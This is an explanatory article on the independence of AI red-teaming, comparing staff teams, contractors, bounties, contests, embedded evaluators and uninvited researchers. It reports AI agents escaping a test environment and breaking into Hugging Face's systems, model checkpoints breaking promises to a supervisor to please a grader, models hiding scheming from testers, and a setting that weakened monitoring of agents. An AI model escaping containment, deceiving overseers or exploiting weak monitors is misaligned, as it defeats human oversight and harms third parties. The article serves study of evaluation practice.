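# Independence and conflicts of interest in industry-involved adversarial testing of AI systems

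## Who tests AI systems for flaws, and what independence means

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use it to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, such as a chatbot explaining how to launder money or drafting threats on request. The companies with the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, employ some testers and pay or invite others. They usually also control what outside testers may examine and publish.

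Researchers disagree about whether outsiders should work on those terms. Some think that taking part makes the systems safer and gives the public at least a partial view of them. Others think the testing mainly protects the companies' reputations, and still others would rather test without the companies' permission. Much of the disagreement is about how independent testers can be of the company whose system they test, and "independent" has several meanings.

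### A term from war games

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to find weaknesses in classified computer systems by attacking them. The term still has a fairly settled meaning in computer security, where people with hacking skills try to break into a particular network or building the way a real intruder would.

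The meaning of "red-teaming" shifted with AI models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in 2023 that red-teaming a chatbot may involve no hacking. Testers type requests in ordinary language and look for a wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets around the developer's restrictions. CSET (2024) reported that people at the hacker conference DEF CON mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean this kind of prompting, and treated attacks on the model itself and its surrounding software as a separate job. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, breaks the usual exercise into four steps: organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to reduce that behaviour and test later models.

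Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming lost part of its purpose when it moved from the military to AI. Military red teams existed to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone committed to it. An AI red team typically receives a finished model and looks for faults in it, without considering whether the company should have built it.

An early official definition of AI red-teaming, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, described it as testing done "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers". Such collaboration is normal in computer security, where network owners commonly hire people to attack their networks. But a network owner suffers when an intruder gets in, and so has a strong reason to want to learn about flaws. When an AI model helps someone commit a crime, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in commissioning the test.

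### First-, second- and third-party testing

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, place testers along a spectrum. First-party testers are the company's own staff, second-party testers are outsiders the company engages, and third-party testers are outsiders it neither engages nor controls. Longpre and colleagues argue that there are far more potential testers outside a company than in it, and that third-party testers cover a wider range of problems, can react quickly to new ones, and have no conflict of interest. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop, summarised by Princeton CITP, also valued third-party evaluation for its independence from company interests, and asked for better terminology.

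The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI companies, uses the term "third-party assessments" for work that its member firms arrange, and lists "methodological independence" among the possible benefits. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, Leonard Tang, chief executive of the testing firm Haize Labs, said the field needed a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". OpenAI was paying Haize Labs for red-teaming, and Anthropic was also a customer. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, this was second-party work, regardless of its quality.

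### The main arrangements

Seven arrangements account for most adversarial testing of AI models. The table gives the usual terms; individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff team | The company | The company | The company |
| Paid contractor | The company | The company | The company, unless the contract gives the contractor some rights |
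| Invited expert | The company, though some experts decline the money | The company | The company, for whatever the nondisclosure agreement covers |
| Bug bounty | The company, for each report it accepts | The company, by setting the scope; often the public product is enough | The finder, within rules the company writes |
| Public contest | Organisers and sponsors | The companies that supply the models | The organisers, on terms they agree with the companies |
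| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's own funders, the company, or both | The company | The evaluator, subject to the company's right to redact |
| Uninvited research | A university, a grant-maker or the researcher | Nobody beyond what any customer gets | The researcher |

A developer's own staff see the most, including versions of a model that lack their final safety training. Contractors do similar work from outside the company. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, includes testers at outsourcing firms who described their job as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks.

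Invited experts bring knowledge that a software company may lack. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI assembled dozens of testers with backgrounds in fields such as biological weapons, disinformation and healthcare. One of them tried five or six successive versions of the model GPT-4o over three months. OpenAI usually asked such testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbade them to reveal certain specifics of the vulnerabilities they saw. Two of the four testers who spoke to Sherwood News wanted anonymity because of those agreements. Most of the testers thought that OpenAI had listened to them and fixed what they found, though readers can't easily check this.

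A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The company decides which flaws count, though a bounty looks like the most open of the paid arrangements. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, but jailbreaking was in scope only 27% of the time. Bounty hunters therefore often cannot get paid for the sort of finding that most people at DEF CON meant by red-teaming. Some programmes also restrict who may take part. Anthropic, for example, made its model safety bounty invitation-only.

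*Reality Check* (2025) defines public contests as those that let members of the general public try a system under controlled or "challenge" conditions. The DEF CON events are the best known. Embedded evaluators are a few outsiders who work inside the company, with access to models, data or staff that the public does not have. Uninvited researchers need no agreement with anybody, but they can use only what the company has released.

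The history of these arrangements explains some of the present argument. OpenAI invited outside experts to try GPT-4 in 2022, before its release in March 2023, and dates its support for independent evaluations of early model versions to that launch. In August 2023 thousands of people signed up for the first public contest at DEF CON, and the executive order followed in October (President Trump revoked it in January 2025). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology access to models before release. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of matters such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Yet in September 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders had often got only the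 final version, shortly before release. That same month, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Many safety researchers thought the terms fell well short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

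### Money, people, access and publication

A tester is independent to the extent that it is free from the tested company's influence. The company can exert influence through money, including fees, free computing time, and the prospect of another contract. It can also have influence if it approves the testers, used to employ them, or might employ them in the future. Testers who need the company's permission to access a model can lose that permission. The company may also influence what they publish. Testers are most independent in publishing when they have editorial control, the final say over a report's conclusions and wording. A redaction right, the company's contractual power to remove non-public information, reduces that independence but does not eliminate it.

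A tester can be independent in some respects and not in others. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce is fairly independent financially because it accepts no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It is less independent in staffing because OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest, among other things, so this power may remove one tie while giving the company a say over who does the testing. Transluce also depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI rules on every request for more, though Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce will set out these conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum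 on minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

An invited expert who turns down the fee can't be accused of doing the work for money, but is bound just as tightly by the nondisclosure agreement. A paid contractor with a firm contractual right to publish would be open to that accusation but free to speak.

Testers with deep access to an AI system usually depend on the company for it, at least while the company controls access. A professor with a university salary and an ordinary customer account does not rely on the company for income, but the company can still close the account. The professor also sees only the released product. An evaluator who wants to examine training records or unreleased models has to get them from the company.

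### Conflict of interest, bias and error

A conflict of interest is a tie or interest that could influence a tester's judgement, whether or not it does. Haize Labs had one when it tested models for OpenAI, because OpenAI was paying. That doesn't show whether its findings were slanted. Bias is when a tester actually goes easier on the company, stops looking sooner or words a result more gently than the evidence warrants, perhaps without noticing. Reading a contract can be enough to establish a conflict, but establishing bias requires a comparison, for instance between what paid and unpaid testers find in the same system.

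Honest error is a separate problem, and it is common in red-teaming. Models answer with some randomness, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. Testers know some kinds of harm better than others. CSET (2025) also noted that a company organising an exercise predicts what harms its model might do, and that those predictions determine who joins the team and which scenarios they try. A wrong prediction leaves some harms untested even if everyone involved is scrupulous.

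Bias in a red team's results is hard to distinguish from error because a red team's typical mistake is to miss a flaw, which favours the company just as bias does. Nobody can tell from a single clean report whether the testers were lucky, careless, badly briefed or inclined to please.

The appearance of a conflict matters even when there is no bias behind it. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A tester who reports a working jailbreak can share the prompt, and anyone with access to the same model can try it, so the tester's finances hardly matter. But when a tester reports finding nothing, readers have to trust that the search was serious. If they know that the company chose and paid the tester, they are right to discount the report somewhat, even if the tester was honest. An honest tester then loses credibility, and the public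 misses information it could have used.

### The same flaw, found by five people

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Suppose a certain wording gets a company's newest model to give detailed help with a chemical weapon, and also works on two rivals' models.

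A staff tester may well find a flaw months before release. Colleagues know the same day, and the company can retrain the model, delay it, or release it anyway. The public reads about the flaw only if the company chooses to describe it, for example in a system card, the document that developers often issue with a new model. The company can stop the employee from publishing the finding, unless the employee turns whistleblower. Rival developers probably hear nothing. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

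If a contractor finds the flaw, the company learns of it when the contractor reports, perhaps before release, and the contract normally lets the company keep the matter private. A contractor that works for several developers, as Haize Labs did, may know that two of its clients have the same flaw while being obliged not to tell either about the other.

The bounty hunter is more likely to find the flaw after release and report it through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The company's reviewers see it next and may first decide whether a jailbreak is in scope. If it is, the hunter usually has to wait for permission before going public or give up the reward. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels, including several that companies do not run. Nine allow public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

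When an embedded evaluator works on Transluce's terms, the outcome depends on which model has the flaw. If OpenAI uses the model only internally, Transluce cannot publish the result, but the full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers. If the model has been released, Transluce can publish, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. If these restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September 2026 include giving the company time to repair flaws before assessors publish them, which would also delay public disclosure.

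The uninvited academic is the last to find the wording, after customers already have the model. The company doesn't know about it until the academic tells them, and the academic can publish it the same day. The company has no contract that would prevent publication, but it can close the academic's account or threaten to sue. Proposals for a safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith testing) are meant to remove that risk. Immediate publication also makes the wording available to anyone who wants to misuse it, so a careful academic would warn the developers first. This requires three separate reports, through channels that Longpre and colleagues found many AI researchers had never heard of.

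## The case for working with the companies

An academic with an ordinary customer account can test only released models, but companies use their models long before releasing them. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

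Supporters of cooperation argue that testers should work inside AI companies because the most important facts are often there. They add that only the company can repair most flaws, and that few people elsewhere have the skills for the work. They also think the public learns more from partial access than from none, provided the testers can say what the company withheld. Supporters have also raised some of the best objections to cooperation.

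### What outsiders cannot see

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, argues that the world needs early warnings because events could move too fast for people to respond once a danger is obvious. Those warnings depend on seeing how companies develop AI and on independent institutions that can analyse the evidence.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why evidence of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, may disappear before release. Testers can catch a schemer in the finished model unless it judges well when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. In that case, they may need to examine checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. Halfway through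 training, a model might reason openly about deceiving its trainers, then show no sign of it by the end. Apollo is very uncertain, but thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training.

Apollo also wants to see the training data and a record of how the company reacted when something went wrong. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning from a model and train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may only have learned not to produce reasoning that alarms people. Someone who tests only the final version can't tell how many rounds there were.

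Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, are more concerned with how companies use their own models. Developers increasingly let AI agents write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The danger depends partly on what those agents are allowed to do and who is watching them. For example, a METR evaluator who worked inside Anthropic in March 2026 found that changing a single setting made the company's monitors much less likely to check an agent's activity. METR thought this very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

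Access to a company doesn't guarantee understanding. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He says auditors mainly need access to people. Charnock and colleagues would accept that, since they want evaluators to interview staff and attend meetings.

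Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a harder objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. An evaluator could therefore have excellent access and still reach no verdict. Apollo Research replies that outsiders can't develop the methods without access, while companies hesitate to give access to people who lack the methods. It proposes starting with small slices of training data or with old training runs, where a leak would do the company less harm. This is a good reason to give researchers access, but it doesn't justify describing their early results as verification.

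Apollo Research sees models' ability to recognise tests as a reason to give evaluators deeper access, because a deceptive model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Yet Transluce, according to Krywko, found in August 2026 that models adjust their answers to who appears to be asking. The answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator embedded at a company may therefore get more cautious answers than usual, but can at least read logs of the model's ordinary work, which an outsider can't.

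### A study of a model in training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) is a good example of what cooperation can produce. In it, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated whether a model does what its developers intend or whatever it believes will earn a high score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so observers can't tell them apart by watching them.

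The researchers' solution was to change what the model believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. According to one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of programming and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated:

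*gap = how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it and the leaders don't, minus how often it uses the style when the leaders prefer it and the grader doesn't*

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For programming styles, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a model that already uses a style almost every time can't use it much more.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's taste, and models tended to assume that the other parties shared it. The researchers removed this ambiguity by giving the grader and another party conflicting tastes. They also taught the beliefs through training, because a capable model that reads about a grader's taste in its task instructions may suspect a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights (learned numerical parameters):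 one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the amount varied between sets.

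None of these checkpoints was the version of o3 that customers used, and the results may not extend beyond programming. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. The documents may also have made the models more honest in general by mentioning honesty so often. o3 was already an old model when the study appeared in July 2026. An old training run is a sensible place for a company to start sharing, but the public learned little about the models OpenAI was training at the time.

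Outsiders could have done part of this work. Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss-120b, so a university group could have invented the method and checked it. The group could also have repeated another of the study's findings, that a version of that model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But it could not have obtained the o3 checkpoints, retrained them, or discovered that the tendency grew during training.

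OpenAI's staff, however, could presumably have done all of it without Apollo Research. The study is good evidence that research of this kind needs the company's help, and weaker evidence that it needs outsiders. It also wasn't an independent check, because OpenAI employees co-wrote it. Apollo gives two reasons for involving outsiders. The first is that a company's alignment teams are rushed and have no product reason to look for a problem that doesn't show in the finished model. The second is that if they did look and found nothing, the public would have little reason to believe them, because the evidence would be confidential.

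### Who can repair a flaw, and who knows how to find it

A journalist or academic can warn people about a dangerous model, but if the weights are secret, only its developer can retrain it. The developer also controls the permissions and monitoring of its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site evaluators can find weaknesses before they cause an incident and then test the fixes under realistic conditions. Companies have some reason to want this. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development, at great cost.

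A tester doesn't necessarily have to join the company, since an outsider can report a flaw and leave the repair to the developer, though the developer may decline to make it. Apollo Research acknowledges that companies want to fix flaws that get in the way of making a model more capable, and that their own engineers are better placed to do so than visiting testers. Outside evaluators are most useful for the flaws that the company has least reason to look for. Apollo concedes in its later principles for embedded evaluations that the practice "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions.

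Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings, sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and having the company publish which recommendations it accepts. As the practice matures, they would also involve the government in particularly serious cases. Without government involvement, the company still decides how to respond.

The premise about expertise is easier to defend. Charnock and colleagues think that relatively few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Developers also know their own training runs far better than outsiders can. Apollo hopes that an outside organisation can gather specialists in scheming and spread their work across several developers, but this will only happen if several developers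 give them access.

But people who learn their trade inside a company may come to see things as the company does. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Using several evaluation organisations would help, since they are unlikely to all become equally friendly with the staff, but it would require more qualified people, who are in short supply.

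### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies were keeping their promises (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Anthropic kept the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

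Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Charnock and colleagues develop the comparison, partly to ease companies' fears about their trade secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI evaluators too, mainly to stop them from taking secrets to a competitor. The American rule also guards against examiners going easy on a bank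 in the hope of a job there.

The comparison is weakest on authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and the bank cannot choose a different one. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, would be at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei also called on governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment, which would narrow the difference.

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter said that all frontier AI companies should embed evaluators, and set five conditions for taking the results seriously:

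- AI companies must not own or govern the evaluation organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and to publish their findings after a redaction process with a time limit and narrow grounds.
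- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same relevant access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories worked for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR and Transluce, so they stood to benefit if companies wanted more of it. They were also asking for rules that would bind their own employers. The letter says embedding should complement, not replace, public transparency and wider access for researchers.

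### Whether some access is better than none

Companies have so far granted much less than the letter asked for. Supporters of cooperation can accept this if evaluators are free to describe what they did not get. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to ask for fuller transcripts because the information they first received had gaps. Their report still reached the wider debate. Amodei linked to it when he described the agents as behaving like "a fanatically devoted collective", and he gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

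*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo soon used that right when its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Without the pilot, the public would not have heard about the disagreement. But *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites researchers who thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. OpenAI would then get credit for inviting assessors without the public getting an assessment.

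Critics worry about that credit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. A company in that position can benefit from hosting respected evaluators whatever they find. Charnock and colleagues list a better reputation among the benefits for developers.

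The usual reply is that evaluators should not claim more than they have done. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It published the clarification because people were confused about whether it was an auditor, so plain disclosure evidently doesn't reach everyone. Someone who reads an evaluator's full report will probably learn from it, but someone who only hears that independent experts examined a model may be more reassured than the evidence justifies. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome OpenAI's pilots and also say clearly that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, though it depends on the criticism reaching as many people as the welcome.

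Companies might also choose partners who are unlikely to challenge them. Anthropic has acknowledged this risk and, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Apollo's public complaint, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, suggests that OpenAI had not picked an especially compliant partner. Whether companies work again with partners who have criticized them will be a better test.

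As one possible concession, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company would be most tempted to do this when the findings were bad, so readers would see a flattering selection of reports. Partial access is clearly better than none only if the company can't cancel the report after seeing the results.

### Why a researcher might sign

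A security researcher who accepts these arguments still has to decide whether to do the work, and secrecy is a large part of that decision. Apollo Research points out that some trade secrets fit into a few sentences. No technical control can make an evaluator forget them, so companies rely on nondisclosure agreements. Evaluation organisations add their own rules. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model or which developer they are working with. They refer to it by a codename and can't discuss the work with most of their colleagues.

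The argument for signing a confidentiality agreement is that a researcher who refuses won't learn the company's secrets anyway, so the public loses nothing if the researcher agrees to keep them. This holds only for things the researcher could not have discovered without inside access. A broadly worded agreement may also cover a flaw that any skilled customer could have found, and the researcher would then no longer be free to warn people about it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to limit the scope of these agreements, and an individual researcher has good reason to ask for the same before signing.

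Taking a job at the company raises the question of whether one person can change anything there. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, however, was still working there.

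Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he too once wondered whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build the technology. Amodei has an interest in making this argument because he needs to staff his company, but it also applies to a tester whose findings the company acts on. It gives a contractor whose reports go unread much less reason to stay. Most of the invited experts who spoke to Sherwood News believed that OpenAI had listened to them.

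Researchers who want to do this work without joining a developer don't have to take a large pay cut. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies on its *Careers* page. The cooling-off periods that Charnock and colleagues propose could be a bigger drawback for an embedded evaluator, because the field is so small that many of the evaluator's likely future employers compete with the tested company.

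## The case that company-run testing mainly serves reputation

Even when testers get good terms and do careful work, their testing can do more for the company's reputation than for its engineers. Critics have said this of expert red teams, public hacking contests and a trial of a video generator by artists, but their objections differ. Some think the testing changes nothing. Others think companies choose which findings to publicise and act on. The mildest critics accept that the work is real and object only that the public trusts the product more than the tests justify.

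| Claim | What should follow if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: testing changes nothing | The product has the same flaws after the test as before | A repair, delay or new warning that someone can trace to a tester's finding |
| Middle: companies publicise and act on findings selectively | Companies make cheap repairs but don't cancel releases, and the published record has gaps where findings would embarrass them | Companies publish humiliating findings in full, or give up revenue because of them |
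| Weak: the public trusts the tests too much | People who hear about a test feel surer of the product than the testers do | Testers and the public give similar estimates of how safe the product is |

The strong claim is the easiest to refute, because a single change traced to the testing is enough, although its defenders can reply that the company would have made the change anyway. The weak claim can be true even if nobody misbehaves, because a scrupulous company that publishes everything will still get too much credit if people take "experts tested this" to mean "experts found this safe".

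Worrying about reputation can make a product safer, so a company's motive doesn't settle the matter. Paras, an AI practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed under a pseudonym, said that developers dread people finding faults in the first week after a launch, and that this drives much of their spending on testing beforehand. But a company that fears bad press has less reason to fix faults that wouldn't make headlines. Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, complained in a 2024 talk listed by tl;dr sec that some self-described AI red teamers do "brand safety work", making it harder for chatbots to say bad things. Paras was more worried about a chatbot giving slightly wrong medical advice, which may never make the news, than about one that swears, which embarrasses its maker at once.

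### Red-teaming as "security theater"

Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer, such as bag searches by a guard who wouldn't recognise a bomb. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked how far AI red-teaming fits that description. They examined six publicly documented exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers, read public comments sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and held a workshop with experts.

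The six exercises differed widely in method, focus and length. Some organisers ran a single round of tests, while others used early results to decide where to look next. One exercise concentrated on risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. In two cases the red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and contest participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Because they were in a hurry, they kept attacking wherever a bad answer came easily, so more difficult kinds of attack may have gone untried.

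The organisers also differed in what they disclosed. They published specific examples of bad behaviour in only three of the six cases. One team released all 38,961 of its attacks, and two released a selection. The others withheld their findings as "too sensitive". Companies usually said what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, and nobody gave the full cost of an exercise. Developers often gave no details of how they had fixed models that were already public, so Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had dealt with the risks their testers found.

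All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for reports and news stories, and companies mostly write such reports about models they are releasing. If an exercise had led a company to withhold a model, the search might have missed it. Their argument about incentives is more convincing. They write that an internal team's conflict of interest will probably keep it from ever recommending that a release be blocked. Outsiders are more likely to recommend this, but they often have no power to enforce it.

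Their verdict is milder than the phrase "security theater" suggests. They think that companies may well use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, and that in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to people treating it as an answer to every worry about AI safety. In their view, public talk about red-teaming does more to "assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to solve the problem. That is a version of the weak claim, and they didn't measure how much anyone trusts the tests. But they did show that a regulator learns little from hearing that a company has red-teamed its model, since that might mean half a year of work by specialists or an hour's work by strangers.

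Feffer and colleagues recommend a list of questions for organisers to answer. Before the exercise, organisers should say which version of the model the team will test, what threat the team has in mind, how much risk is acceptable, how the team will judge success, and what incentives the testers have. Afterwards, they should say who can read the report, justify anything they withhold, and name whoever is in charge of the repairs. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to list important risks that the team knowingly left untested. A company could still answer selectively, but readers would at least see which answers were missing.

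### The DEF CON contest of 2023

In May 2023, the White House announced that leading developers would let the public attack their chatbots at DEF CON in Las Vegas that August. In a press release quoted in Freethink's *Hackers get AI to share credit card info and endorse hate speech*, it promised an "independent exercise" that would inform researchers and the public and help companies fix what the testers found. The AI Village organised it with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that assesses algorithms. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to Nvidia, Microsoft also took part, which may be why some accounts list nine companies. Another company, Scale AI, built the testing platform.

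About 2,200 people took part in fifty-minute sessions. They could choose among 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a credit card number or claim to be sentient, and scored points for each success. The organisers hid which company had made each model. They counted 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations over two and a half days, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

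CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes some of the results. A doctoral student asked a model to play an actor playing Hitler in a musical, and got a love song about the Holocaust. An 11-year-old got detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist. The judges disagreed about some results, such as whether a model that said doctors have more value than other professions had called some groups of people less valuable than others.

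The companies had practical reasons to take part in the contest. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't red-team at scale by itself. Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, said in CyberScoop's *Hacker vs. machine at DEF CON* that it was hard to recreate a group as varied as the contest's participants internally or by hiring experts. In one earlier collection of attacks by paid workers, about 50 people had produced some 80% of the attacks. The companies could expect the contest to produce attacks from a much broader group, and fairly cheaply.

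CyberScoop reported that it took the White House's involvement to convince the companies to join, which suggests the exercise was not just a publicity stunt, since they should have been eager to join one. But they also got terms that limited the embarrassment. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," said Cattell, one of the organisers. The final report seemed unlikely to compare one company's model with another's, although customers would probably have found that useful. Companies that wanted the data but not the comparison were behaving much as we would expect if the middle claim were true.

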